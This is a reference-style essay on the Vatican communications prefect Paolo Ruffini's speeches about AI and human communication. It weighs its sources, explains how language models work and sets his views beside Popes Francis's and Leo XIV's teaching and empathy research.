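# Paolo Ruffini on human dignity and the limits of machines in communication

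## Paolo Ruffini, his Vatican office and his statements on AI

Paolo Ruffini is an Italian journalist who headed the Dicastery for Communication, the Vatican department that runs the Holy See's media, from July 2018 to 31 October 2026. In speeches from 2024 to 2026, he argued that communication is a relationship between persons, and that artificial intelligence calculates but cannot provide relationship, conscience or wisdom. His view of communication can be summarized as "irreducibly human", though he does not use that phrase in his known speeches.

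### Career and office

Ruffini came to the Vatican from newspapers and broadcasting. He had directed Rai 3, a channel of the Italian state broadcaster, then the private channel La7, then TV2000, the Italian bishops' television channel. In July 2018 Pope Francis made him prefect, or head, of a dicastery, one of the departments of the Roman Curia, the Holy See's central administration. He was the first lay person to lead one, according to The Tablet's *Pope Leo XIV Names Laywoman Prefect for Communication* (2026).

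The department was only three years old when Ruffini took over. Francis had set it up in June 2015, at first as a secretariat, and much of Ruffini's work was merging media that had long run separately. He was responsible for the Vatican News website, Vatican Radio, the newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, the Holy See Press Office, a publishing house, a printing press and a film archive. By the end of his term these media worked in 58 languages, according to InfoVaticana's *El Dicasterio para la Comunicación despide a Ruffini tras ocho años* (2026). Dulle (2026), in *The changing face of Vatican communications*, called the result a "Frankenstein" of different organisations. According to *Pope introduces new communications chief who shows a more informal approach* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, Vatican financial officials had long criticised the office's budget and staffing,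 and journalists complained that it answered them slowly or not at all.

In May 2023 the dicastery published *Towards Full Presence*, a reflection on how Christians should behave on social media, which Ruffini signed (Caminada, 2023). In 2026 the dicastery joined a new Vatican commission on AI, alongside the departments for doctrine, education and human development and three pontifical academies. A notice from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Pope Leo XIV*, lists the members.

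On 2 June 2026, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, named María Montserrat Alvarado as the next prefect. Alvarado, a 39-year-old Mexican-American, was then president of EWTN News, a large US Catholic media company. Ruffini said in a statement that he was leaving because the set retirement age is 70. His staff said goodbye to him on 30 October, and Alvarado took over on 1 November, becoming the first laywoman outside a religious order to lead a dicastery. It is unclear whether she will maintain his position on AI. She told EWTN that she was carrying out a vision she received from the pope, so Leo XIV's own teaching is probably the better guide to the office's future position.

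### The statements and how far to trust them

Ruffini spoke about AI mainly to people who work in Catholic media. Ten of his statements on AI and communication survive from these years, and their condition varies widely.

| Date | Place | Audience | Form in which the words survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 May 2024 | Vatican | Artists, journalists, business people and Church workers | Full text, in Italian |
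| 27 June 2024 | Vatican | Experts in AI and communication | Three questions quoted in a news report |
| 5 August 2024 | Lipa City, Philippines | Over 300 Catholic communicators | Long quotations from a recorded speech |
| 26 August 2024 | Manaus, Brazil | Church assembly for the Amazon region | English phrases from a Spanish video message |
| 23 November 2024 | Bangalore, India | National Catholic media conference | Quotations and paraphrase |
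| August 2025 | Accra, Ghana | African Catholic journalists | Quotations from an address that a colleague read out |
| 10 October 2025 | Rome | International news agencies | Quotations and paraphrase |
| 10 December 2025 | Hong Kong | Asian bishops and media workers | Mostly paraphrase, with short quotations |
| 21 May 2026 | Rome | Professors, journalists and engineers | One quoted sentence |
| July 2026 (report of 25 July) | Probably Brazil | Conference audience | One paragraph of quotations, in Italian |

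The only complete speech available, *Intervento di Paolo Ruffini* (2024), hardly touches on machines. In it, Ruffini welcomed guests to a photography exhibition and a symposium on art and communication. He used the word "algorithm" once, to tell them that no algorithm or recipe exists for their work, and he did not mention AI. The speech is good evidence of how he understood communication, but the evidence for his views on AI comes from reports.

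*The algorithm at the service of humankind* (Raviart and Merlo, 2024) includes only three questions from Ruffini's opening remarks at the June conference, but they are long and could be a fair part of what he said. The Vatican's programme, *L'algoritmo al servizio dell'uomo* (2024), allots fifteen minutes to greetings from three speakers, so he had five minutes if they shared the time equally.

Ruffini reused material in his Lipa City and Bangalore speeches, so each can be used to check the other. April, Lagarde and Saludes (2024), in *Dr. Ruffini*, quote him in Lipa City asking whether AI will deprive people of the warmth "that only in-person communication can provide". Three months later, Bordoni (2024), in *Prefect of Vatican Communications*, quotes the same clause from Bangalore with "true communication" in place of "in-person communication". This small difference matters to anyone who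 wants to know whether he thought a video call could be true communication. The Lipa City report ends with an unattributed remark about exploitation through control of algorithms and data. Bordoni quotes Ruffini making much the same point, so the remark very likely came from his Lipa City speech as well.

In Lipa City, Ruffini listed things that technology cannot replace, among them freedom, conversion and gratuitous love. Lomonaco, in *Ruffini*, reports almost the same list from an earlier talk to the Catholic media association SIGNIS in Seoul. The Southern Cross, in *Vatican* (2022), dates that talk to 16 August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two newsrooms recorded nearly identical words two years apart, which is a good reason to trust the wording. The earlier date also means that he first made this part of his case about digital technology in general and only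 later applied it to AI.

Ruffini's exact words are harder to establish for the Hong Kong bishops' meeting, where he gave his longest known treatment of AI. The fullest account, Radio Veritas Asia's *At Hong Kong Bishops’ Meet, Vatican Official Warns of AI’s Human Risks* (2025), is mostly in the reporter's own words, with a few short quotations from Ruffini. It quotes him directly as saying "True wisdom cannot come from machines and algorithms." The line that calculation must not claim the place of prophecy and wisdom is not in quotation marks, so the thought is presumably his but the phrasing may be the reporter's. The Sunday Examiner's *Act to safeguard humanity from AI risks, Vatican official says* (2025) is not an independent source, since it credits its account to Radio Veritas Asia. Vatican News also covered the meeting in *Hong Kong* (2025).

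Ruffini was in charge of many of the outlets that reported on him. Vatican News carried the reports from the June conference, Lipa City and Bangalore, although the Lipa City report came from LiCAS News, an Asian Catholic agency. Vatican News also published *Ruffini*, Piccini's account of his October 2025 keynote. The account says the news agencies met the pope the day before the keynote. Leo XIV (2025) spoke to them on 9 October, in *Audience with participants in the 39th Conference of the MINDS International Association*, so the keynote was on 10 October. The source for the Manaus message is *We need a communication based on humanity* (2024) in L'Osservatore Romano, which was also part of his department.

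In reports on Ruffini by his own staff, selective coverage is a more serious concern than misquotation. Staff can usually get the text of a speech and have good reason to copy it correctly. An outside outlet also covered the Accra address, which allows a check on accuracy. Catholic Trends (2025) and Aquilino, in *Ruffini*, agree almost word for word on his appeal to read history "with the intelligence of the heart, with the wisdom of love". But staff reporters are unlikely to dwell on a weak argument or seek out a critic. The reports from Lipa City, Bangalore and Hong Kong include no questions from the audience and no replies to objections, so they leave it unclear how he would have defended his claims.

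The sources for the last two statements contain only short excerpts. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Warns That AI ‘Deepfakes’ Threaten the Human Experience* quotes one sentence from the conference his dicastery held in Rome in May 2026, a warning against "passively accepting the idea that knowledge no longer belongs to us". The source for the July speech is Zazoom's *Ruffini l' altra strada è una comunicazione fondata sul dono di sé* (2026), which reposts a paragraph from Vatican News. Only the original's web address indicates a connection to Brazil. In that paragraph, he objects to an approach that reduces everything to calculation, business and marketing, but he does not mention AI.

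Ruffini may not have coined the phrases quoted from him. L'Osservatore Romano remarks that he was echoing Francis in the Manaus message, and he knew the pope's writing on the subject closely. Exaudi's *Paolo Ruffini* (2024) records that in January 2024 he signed the preface to a collection of Francis's messages on communication.

### What a language model does

In June 2024 Ruffini asked whether everything can be reduced to "a statistical probability", and in Hong Kong he described AI as "a statistical gamble". Both phrases describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better than they describe AI in general.

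A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. After "The pope lives in the", it might give "Vatican" a probability of 0.8 and "palace" 0.05 (the figures are invented). The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. A full answer is a long chain of such steps, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step:

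P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the next one and so on, and the upright bar means "given".

The probabilities come from training. Engineers start with a network of many millions or billions of adjustable numbers and run it over an enormous amount of text. At each position, they compare the prediction with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p shrinks. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this a vast number of times.

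Developers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass some test, such as code that runs correctly. After this, the model's probabilities no longer just follow the patterns of the original writing. Many products also connect the model to a search engine or other programs and let it write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Nothing in the basic procedure checks a sentence against the world, so a fluent falsehood can be a highly probable output. This supports the word "gamble". But "statistical" describes only how the program learns and picks its tokens, not how rich a picture of the subject the network has to build up to predict well.

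### Speeches, messages, notes and encyclicals

Catholics give a prefect's speech less authority than the papal documents it draws on. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church and often addresses everyone else too. It is one of the most authoritative forms of ordinary papal teaching, though this does not make every sentence in it infallible. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May.

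Two departments of the Vatican's Curia, the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. Ruffini's dicastery was not one of them. A doctrinal note draws its authority from the pope's approval.

A papal message is the pope's own text for a particular occasion. Messages for World Communications Day have appeared every year since 1967, according to *Towards Full Presence* (Vatican, 2023), and began to discuss computers in the 1990s. Francis (2024) devoted that year's message, *Intelligenza artificiale e sapienza del cuore*, to AI. It is hard to say whether such a message outranks a doctrinal note. The pope signs the message himself, but its purpose is pastoral, while a note sets out doctrine at length. The Second Vatican Council's constitution *Lumen gentium* (1964) told Catholics to judge a pope's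 intention by the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching and how he words it, which does not give a simple ranking either.

A prefect's speech has no teaching authority of its own. A prefect runs a department on the pope's behalf, and at a conference he explains and applies what the Church teaches. As a layman, Ruffini also had no part in the bishops' teaching office. *Towards Full Presence* carries somewhat more weight than his speeches because the dicastery issued it as an official document, but its subtitle presents it as a pastoral reflection.

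Ruffini made five of the ten statements before *Antiqua et Nova* appeared in January 2025, and nine before the Vatican published the encyclical. His 2024 speeches therefore cannot draw on either text. Where they agree with *Antiqua et Nova*, the most likely common source is Francis, especially his message of January 2024. Ruffini made a phrase from that message, "wisdom of the heart", central to what he told the assembly in Manaus.

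## Communication as a relationship between persons

In August 2024, Ruffini told the Manaus assembly that communication is a *cum munus*, or "mutual gift", which comes from the relationship people form "by speaking, listening and understanding the other", according to L'Osservatore Romano. *Cum* is Latin for "with", and *munus* can mean a gift, a duty or an office. Ruffini mentioned only the gift, but the sense of duty also fits his view that people are responsible for what they say.

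### Giving and transmitting

Engineers use the word "communication" differently. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon described it as reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and he deliberately left the meaning of the message out of his theory. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so one of eight equally likely messages carries 3 bits, whether it is a marriage proposal or a part number. The penalty used to train language models is the same quantity with a different base for the logarithm. It doesn't depend on who sent the message or whether the sender meant it, which are the things that mattered most to Ruffini.

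In the preface he signed in January 2024, Ruffini wrote that "communicating is not just connecting" and warned of "maximum connection and minimum communication", in Exaudi's rough English translation. One of his examples came from television, where he used to work and where "share" means a percentage of the audience. He wanted the word to mean sharing again. The preface also lists things technology cannot replace, including freedom, love and the meeting between people. "Here is the root of all communication", he wrote of them. He repeated the list in Lipa City in August 2024, but the report from there does not include that sentence.

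Ruffini was not hostile to media. In *Arte e comunicazione per promuovere il cambiamento*, the complete speech from that May, Ruffini (2024) said that relationships between people are what move things, and that beauty is not the result of a calculation. He also praised radio, where words breathe; print, where words remain; and the web, which links words, images and people. Given how he talked about radio, he probably thought that any "true" communication, not only the "in-person" kind, can give the warmth he spoke of in Bangalore. He also delivered the Lipa City line in a recorded speech.

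The phrase "gift of self" is harder to attribute to Ruffini. It appears without quotation marks in the headline of the July 2026 report that Zazoom reposted, so an editor may have chosen it. The words quoted from that speech are about guarding ("custodire") the communion that unites people, along with their talents, stories and encounters. However, Aquilino quotes nearly the same phrase from Ruffini's August 2025 address in Accra, where he called communication a "mutual gift of ourselves". He may have taken "of ourselves" from Pope Francis. In January 2025, Francis put aside his prepared speech to journalists and told them that to communicate is to go out of oneself a little and give something of oneself to the other, according to Opus Dei (2025).

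### The argument step by step

Ruffini did not set out his view as a formal argument. Pieced together from his speeches, it goes roughly like this:

1. Communication joins persons who give something of themselves and answer for what they give.
2. A machine has no self to give, and it cannot answer for anything.
3. So a machine can carry communication between persons, but it cannot be a party to it.

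His words support some parts of this better than others. The idea of a gift is in the Manaus and Accra texts. On responsibility, he quotes Francis in the preface saying that the best antidote to falsehood is people who "take responsibility in the use of language". He did not say explicitly that a machine has no self, but he came closest in the preface, where he wrote that human intelligence has a resource the machine lacks, "the heart, the feeling". The conclusion fits his remarks in Bangalore. Bordoni reports that he called AI potentially very useful there but said that the basic question is about "the relationship between humans, not algorithms".

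It is unclear whether the opening premise defines all communication or describes good communication. As a definition, it is far too narrow. It would exclude lies, advertisements and bus timetables, so excluding chatbots as well would tell us little about them. Ruffini usually qualified "communication" with a word such as "true" or "authentic", and in Piccini's account of the October 2025 keynote he argued that authentic communication is possible only when it rests on genuine relationships. He was therefore probably describing an ideal. This reading makes the premise much easier to accept, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a machine cannot take part in the best kind of communication. Someone could accept that conclusion and still use a chatbot for everyday information.

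A sceptic would most strongly dispute Ruffini's claim that a machine has no self. He asserted it, but the surviving texts give no argument against the view that some future machine could have experiences of its own. His claim that a machine cannot answer for its words is easier to defend for now. Nobody can fine a chatbot or make it ashamed, so the responsibility falls on the company that runs it or the person who uses it. But this depends partly on law and custom, which can change.

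### Francis's message of January 2024

Much of the argument goes back to one paragraph in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, the English text of Pope Francis's (2024) World Communications Day message. Francis wrote that information "cannot be separated from living relationships". He added that these relationships involve the body and immersion in the real world, connect human experiences as well as data, and need compassion, sharing and sensitivity to faces.

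Francis's example in the next paragraph is war reporting. He mentions journalists who were injured or killed so that others could see what they had seen, and says that only direct contact with suffering makes the absurdity of war clear. He is not demanding that people meet face to face, since the reader may be thousands of miles away, but the reporter has to be physically at the scene. Francis accordingly welcomed AI in the media as long as it supports journalism on the ground and does not eliminate it. This point is more practical than Ruffini's talk of gifts. It rests on the fact that a language model has not been at the scene, so it doesn't depend on whether machines have selves.

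Francis ended with eleven questions, followed by a paragraph on what would depend on the answers. Reports by Raviart and Merlo and by April and colleagues show that Ruffini reused some of this material in June and August 2024.

| Francis, January 2024 | Ruffini, 2024 | What Ruffini changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How can we safeguard the professionalism and dignity of media workers? | June: how can we protect media workers from the arrival of AI? | He added the right to inform and be informed |
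| How can we ensure that platforms are interoperable? | June: how can we make the large platforms investing in generative AI interoperable? | He added a purpose: that they should not reduce people to a store of data |
| Will AI create new castes, or more equality? | August: can AI promote equality and not new hierarchies of informational power? | Little, judging by the reporter's paraphrase |
| No equivalent | August: will AI strengthen relationships, or make lonely people lonelier? | The question is new |

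Platforms are interoperable when their users can exchange messages and data across them, which makes it easier to leave any one company. Ruffini's other June question was about reducing everything to probability. It echoes Francis's warning about "abstract calculations" earlier in the message.

In Bangalore, Ruffini followed the pope's wording even more closely. His phrase "new classes based on informational dominance" is an almost literal translation of the Italian text, in which Francis wrote of new castes based on "dominio informativo". The official English version has "access to information", so Ruffini was presumably working from the Italian.

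Ruffini added the question about loneliness to the list himself. It follows from his definition of communication as a relationship, since the obvious question about a new tool is then how it affects people's relationships.

### Translation, condolence and forgery

Machine translation between two people is the easiest case for the argument, and Francis listed it among AI's benefits. Each person has something to say to the other, and the software translates it. A human interpreter is not really a party to the conversation either, but can be held to account for a mistake and can stop to ask what a speaker meant. If software turns a hesitant apology into a confident one, the speakers may not notice, because neither knows the other's language, and the person apologising then has to answer for words he did not choose.

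Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a condolence letter, signs it and posts it. The signer answers for the letter, which meets one of Ruffini's two conditions. Whether he has also given something of himself depends on what he did. People have long sent cards with printed verses, and someone who reads several drafts and changes the lines that don't sound like the dead man has given some time and thought. Someone who signs without reading still answers for the letter but has given very little of himself, and Ruffini did not say which condition matters more.

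People who receive such letters do seem to care who wrote them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them, according to a notice of the same title from the Hebrew University Psychology Department (2025). Their positive feelings dropped significantly when they suspected that AI had helped with a reply they believed was human, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. That situation is close to the condolence letter. The signer therefore has a reason to hide the chatbot's part, and the letter comforts partly because the bereaved person is mistaken about who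 wrote it.

A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or recording that makes a real person appear to do or say something. Francis mentioned being the subject of one. The person shown has given nothing, and the maker usually hides and takes no responsibility, so on Ruffini's account a deepfake only imitates communication. That seems right, but it has little to do with machines lacking selves, since a forged letter fails in the same way and a human forger has a self. The fault is in the deception, as Francis also held when he wrote that simulation becomes perverse "when it distorts our relationship with others and with reality".

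### The lonely person and the chatbot

The hardest case is a lonely person who talks to a chatbot and feels heard. Nobody is hiding anything, and there is no second person whose words the machine might be relaying.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, tested whether people choose empathy from a human or an AI, and how they react to what they receive. In their first study, 152 adults recruited online imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died. Each time, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read a reply from that source. Research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the others. Two further studies repeated the experiment with 196 and 195 US undergraduates. The second of these used stronger human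 replies, some by trained crisis responders. A fourth study used participants' own experiences.

Participants significantly preferred to choose a human. Yet when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better, felt more heard, and thought more effort had gone into the replies. The effort rating is odd from Ruffini's point of view, because effort is one of the signs by which people recognise a gift, and participants saw more of it in text that a program produces in seconds.

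Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht had found something similar among onlookers in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). Across four experiments, 556 participants compared AI and human replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from crisis responders and even when they knew who had written each reply.

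This finding is compatible with the labelling studies because the designs differ. Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the label, so they measured the negative effect of the label alone. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and the AI's were apparently good enough to outweigh that effect. It can be true both that people value a human author and that chatbots often write more comforting messages than humans do.

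Ruffini asked whether AI will make lonely people lonelier, which researchers can test. But these experiments measured reactions to short written replies, mostly about imagined situations or other people's lives. Someone who feels heard after reading a reply may be no less lonely a year later. A better test would randomly assign lonely people to use a chatbot or not for months, and record how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with others. If the chatbot users ended up less lonely and saw their friends as often as before, his worry would look misplaced.

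That result would not refute Ruffini's claim that the chatbot is not a party to communication. No rating scale can detect whether someone is listening, because people can feel heard when nobody is and ignored when somebody is. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to a psychologist named Perry (very likely Anat Perry, a co-author of the labelling studies), makes the related point that a parent's empathy for a child does not lose its value because the child fails to recognise it. The article uses this example against the view that only human empathy is worth having, which it says Perry merely assumes. But the example also supports Ruffini, because if the recipient's attitude doesn't determine what empathy is worth, then a lonely person's sense of being heard doesn't determine whether there is a relationship.

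The experiments give Ruffini some indirect support. Participants kept choosing humans although they liked the AI's replies better, and Workplace Insight reports that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer at once. People apparently value having a person reply, apart from the comfort the reply brings. They could be wrong to value this, but many people, whatever their religion, already seem to share Ruffini's idea of communication. Leo XIV took up the same worry in January 2026, when he warned against relying on AI as an omniscient "friend", as USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* reports.

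### The dicastery's own rule

Ruffini's deputy, Lucio Ruiz, turned the argument into a working rule. Ruiz, an Argentine priest, was the dicastery's secretary from 2015 until he moved to the Vatican's charity department on 1 September 2026, according to the Diocese of Hallam's *Msgr Ruiz appointed Secretary of the Dicastery for the Service of Charity*. He did not oppose new technology, and at the June 2024 conference he pointed out that the Vatican had taken up printing soon after Gutenberg, opened a radio station with Marconi in 1931 and launched its web portal in 1994.

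In a 2026 speech to people in the audiovisual industry, Ruiz used the English phrase "AI assisted, human led" for the rule that a machine may suggest but a human must take responsibility (transcript in Prima Pagina News, 2026). His reason, like Ruffini's, was that communication is also relationship, responsibility and trust, not just the production of content. He listed what AI can do for media, including transcribing, translating, cataloguing, searching archives and producing material, but did not say which of these Vatican media use it for. The only measure he described as part of the dicastery's own projects was work on C2PA, a technical standard that attaches a signed record of origin to an image, video or recording. Such a record can help show who published a file and how it was edited, though not whether its content is true. This is a sensible response to deepfakes because it lets publishers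 take responsibility for their material.

The rule is less specific about how much a human has to do. In an organisation that publishes in dozens of languages, an editor could approve a machine translation in a language he cannot read, and the process would be human-led only formally. A competent editor could also approve an article that a model had drafted in its entirety. Someone would then be responsible for every word, as Ruiz asks, but it is doubtful that anyone would have given the reader much of himself.

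## Calculation, wisdom and conscience

Ruffini's second argument is that people must not hand their thinking over to AI, because AI calculates and calculation is not wisdom. The argument concerns how far people should rely on chatbots, which might be useful sources of knowledge or advice even if they cannot be parties to communication. He developed it in three speeches over two years.

### What Ruffini said

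In June 2024, according to Raviart and Merlo, Ruffini said that AI "translates everything into calculation", then asked whether we can reduce everything to a statistical probability. He clearly expected the answer to be no, but their report includes no reason for it.

Radio Veritas Asia quotes Ruffini as saying in Hong Kong in December 2025 that intelligence "cannot be artificial" and that what people call AI is "calculation" or "a statistical gamble". He granted that it helps with reasoning, research, summaries and translation, but objected that its appearance of neutrality can hide its errors and its owners' interests. People may then believe that it offers total knowledge, a belief he compared to the original sin, the wish "to be like God". He also wanted to preserve the difference between *chronos*, the time a clock measures, and *kairos*, the right moment for something, which a program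 that saves hours of work may not help a person recognise.

Ruffini attributed the risk to the people who own, programme and use the machines. He cited Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, on how hard it is to trust code that one did not entirely write. He was almost certainly referring to Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which is about compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes. The first adds a secret password to the login program whenever the compiler builds that program, and the second adds both changes to any new compiler it builds. The password still works after the culprit deletes every trace of the changes from the source code. Reading the source therefore proves little, and Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people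 who wrote the software.

This partly fits Ruffini's emphasis on people. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside a language model, so even an honest company may not know everything its model will do. Pope Francis had acknowledged this in June 2024, when he told G7 leaders that neither users nor programmers would fully control the good use of advanced AI. Ruffini doesn't account for this problem when he says that the risks come from people rather than machines.

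In the May 2026 speech, Ruffini warned of a different danger, that of accepting that knowledge no longer belongs to us. De Carvalho (2026) gives a longer version of this warning in *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities*. "Belongs" could refer to ownership, and the physicist Mario Rasetti had told the June 2024 conference that "knowledge is becoming private property". But Ruffini went on to warn against the idea that systems we have built can be "entrusted with thinking for us", so he was probably more worried about people giving up the effort to think. More accurate software would not remove this danger and might increase it, since people would have less reason to check the answers.

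### What he took from Francis

Ruffini used "calculation" to mean producing outputs from statistical patterns in data. Wisdom, which Francis called "wisdom of the heart", is the capacity to join knowledge, experience and purpose in judging what matters. Francis described it as a virtue that lets people connect their decisions with the consequences, among other things. In Catholic usage, conscience is a person's judgement that an act is right or wrong. The person must answer for that judgement, which is more than a feeling and can be mistaken.

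Of the three claims, Ruffini himself argued only for the one about calculation. "Statistical gamble" may be his own phrase, but popes had already made related points. Francis warned in January 2024 that the word "intelligence" can mislead, and Leo XIV (2025) said in *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference* that access to data "must not be confused with intelligence".

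Ruffini's remarks about wisdom come largely from Francis. In *Pope*, McLellan (2024) quotes Francis as writing in his January 2024 message that "human beings alone are capable of making sense of that data". In the same message, Francis denies that people can get wisdom from machines and mentions the temptation to become like God.

Conscience is the least prominent of the three themes in the reports from Hong Kong. Ruffini mentions it only when citing Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher, on the new attitude that technology requires. Radio Veritas Asia reports that this attitude is rooted in "freedom, conscience, and responsibility", while Vatican News gives "conscience, responsibility, and truth", so the exact wording is uncertain. The reference to Guardini, too, probably came to Ruffini through Francis. A notice in the newspaper Avvenire, printed with an extract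 from Floridi (2024), presents Guardini as the starting point of Francis's message and lists Ruffini among the contributors to a book of commentaries on it.

### Francis's address to the G7

Francis gave a fuller version of the argument on 14 June 2024, thirteen days before Ruffini's June speech. He read only part of it aloud because of time limits, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The complete text is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

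Francis starts from the idea that AI is a tool whose benefits and harms depend on how it is used, just as our ancestors used flint knives both to cut hides and to kill each other. But he adds that a knife is under its user's control, while AI can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow it, make choices independently of any person.

He next distinguishes a choice from a decision. A machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings can also decide, which takes practical evaluation and the wisdom that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. For example, a route planner can choose the fastest of four roads to a town, but a person decides whether to drive there to see a brother after a long quarrel.

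Francis concludes that decisions must stay with people. The distinction between a technical choice and a decision does not prove this on its own, because a machine's choice might still turn out better than the person's own decision. Francis also appeals to dignity, arguing that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives, presumably even when they make them badly. In the English text, he asks for "proper human control" over AI's choices. The Italian text, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (Francis, 2024), has "controllo significativo", which is closer to "meaningful human control", the usual term in debates about autonomous weapons. Francis wants lethal autonomous weapons banned.

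Francis describes how AI works and doubts that it produces anything new, then turns to ethics and politics. He says an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. Societies rank values differently, so he looks for principles they can share, and he praises the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 declaration whose signatories include Microsoft and IBM. He says politics must then create the conditions for using AI well. Ruffini asked for something similar in Lipa City seven weeks later. April and colleagues quote him as saying "We need rules, we need ethics" and that AI challenges politics, philosophers and educators.

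None of Ruffini's surviving statements cites the address, so the link is only a parallel. He must have known about it, because El Cronista's *El importante mensaje en clave del papa Francisco* quotes him welcoming the pope's invitation beforehand and calling AI "a frontier of our humanity", and his own department's news service covered the event in *Pope to G7* (Tulloch, 2024). But the Vatican's programme for the June conference presents it as a discussion of Francis's January message, which Ruffini demonstrably used.

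The address never uses the word "conscience", but it cites the paragraph on conscience (paragraph 16) in *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's document on the Church in the modern world.

### The judge and the prisoner

Francis's main example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. It estimates the probability that he will commit the same crime again, using data such as the type of offence, his behaviour in prison, his ethnic origin and his credit rating. One common method, logistic regression, adds up points for the recorded facts and turns the total, x, into a probability:

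p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Say a prisoner's record gives x = −1.4, so that p is about 0.20 (all the figures here are invented). An old unpaid parking fine adds 0.6, which raises x to −0.8 and p to about 0.31. If the software recommends home confinement only when p is below 0.25, the fine changes its recommendation.

Comparing 0.31 with 0.25 is a choice in Francis's sense, but setting the limit at 0.25 was a decision, because somebody had to weigh future crimes against the time prisoners spend away from their families. Data on reoffending cannot show how to do that. The judge then has to make a decision about this particular man. A judge who follows every recommendation leaves the outcome to the software, as Francis feared, even though a person signs the order.

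Francis adds that human beings can surprise us, which a machine "cannot take into account". This is only partly right. A probability of 0.31 already allows for surprises, because it implies that about 69 of 100 prisoners with the same record will not reoffend. The software can't tell whether this man will reoffend, but the judge can't be sure either, and may guess less accurately. The software can also be biased. If the police patrol one district more heavily, they record more of its residents' offences, and the software will rate those residents as riskier. A judge reading the same files could make the same mistake.

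So the example is more about responsibility than accuracy. A judge can give the prisoner reasons and change them in response to what he says, and the prisoner can appeal against them. The prisoner can fairly object that the behaviour of other people with his credit rating is not a reason about him.

### Does calculation rule out understanding?

On the functional view, intelligence is the ability to perform certain tasks, whoever or whatever performs them. Someone who holds this view will reject Ruffini's claim that intelligence cannot be artificial. His reason was that AI is calculation, but describing a system's mechanism does not settle whether the system understands anything. A neuroscientist could describe an Italian speaker's brain entirely as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, and that person would still understand Italian. Predicting the next token can also involve working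 something out, since the most reliable way to predict what follows "347 × 26 =" is to multiply the numbers.

The philosopher John Searle challenged the functional view in 1980 by imagining himself in a room, answering Chinese questions by following an English rulebook for arranging the characters. His answers might be perfect although he understood no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics answer that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room might understand. Philosophers still disagree, and Ruffini's surviving remarks add no argument on either side.

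Francis offered a separate reason for thinking that calculation leaves something out. He told the G7 that AI depends on algebra, so it "can only examine realities formalised in numerical terms". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a digital recording of a requiem is also a list of numbers, and people still weep at it. Missing data is a more serious problem. De Carvalho reports that at Ruffini's May 2026 conference, the Mexican professor Paola Ricaurte Quijano described a chatbot that could not write in Mixe, an indigenous language with over 100,000 speakers. But a developer could fix that with enough Mixe text.

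Ruffini didn't need to deny that machines are intelligent. In *L'Intelligenza ci tiene in vita*, the Italian theologian Mancuso (2026) grants that there is only one intelligence and says that its seal is the heart. The ancient Egyptians were superb at calculation, he writes, yet their test of a human being was justice. In their judgement of the dead, the heart was weighed against the feather of Maat, the goddess of justice. Mancuso's position is better than Ruffini's because it holds however much machines improve.

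### New mathematics and old advice

Francis told the G7 that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only repeats those it finds. He preferred to call it "reinforcing", because it treats an idea as more valid the more often it finds it. There is some truth in this. Suppose that ten training texts contain the same question, and that nine follow it with a false answer and one with the right answer. If the model gives the false answer probability p, the average training penalty is

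−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.9. Training on text alone therefore teaches the model to repeat the error about as often as people do, although later training can correct it.

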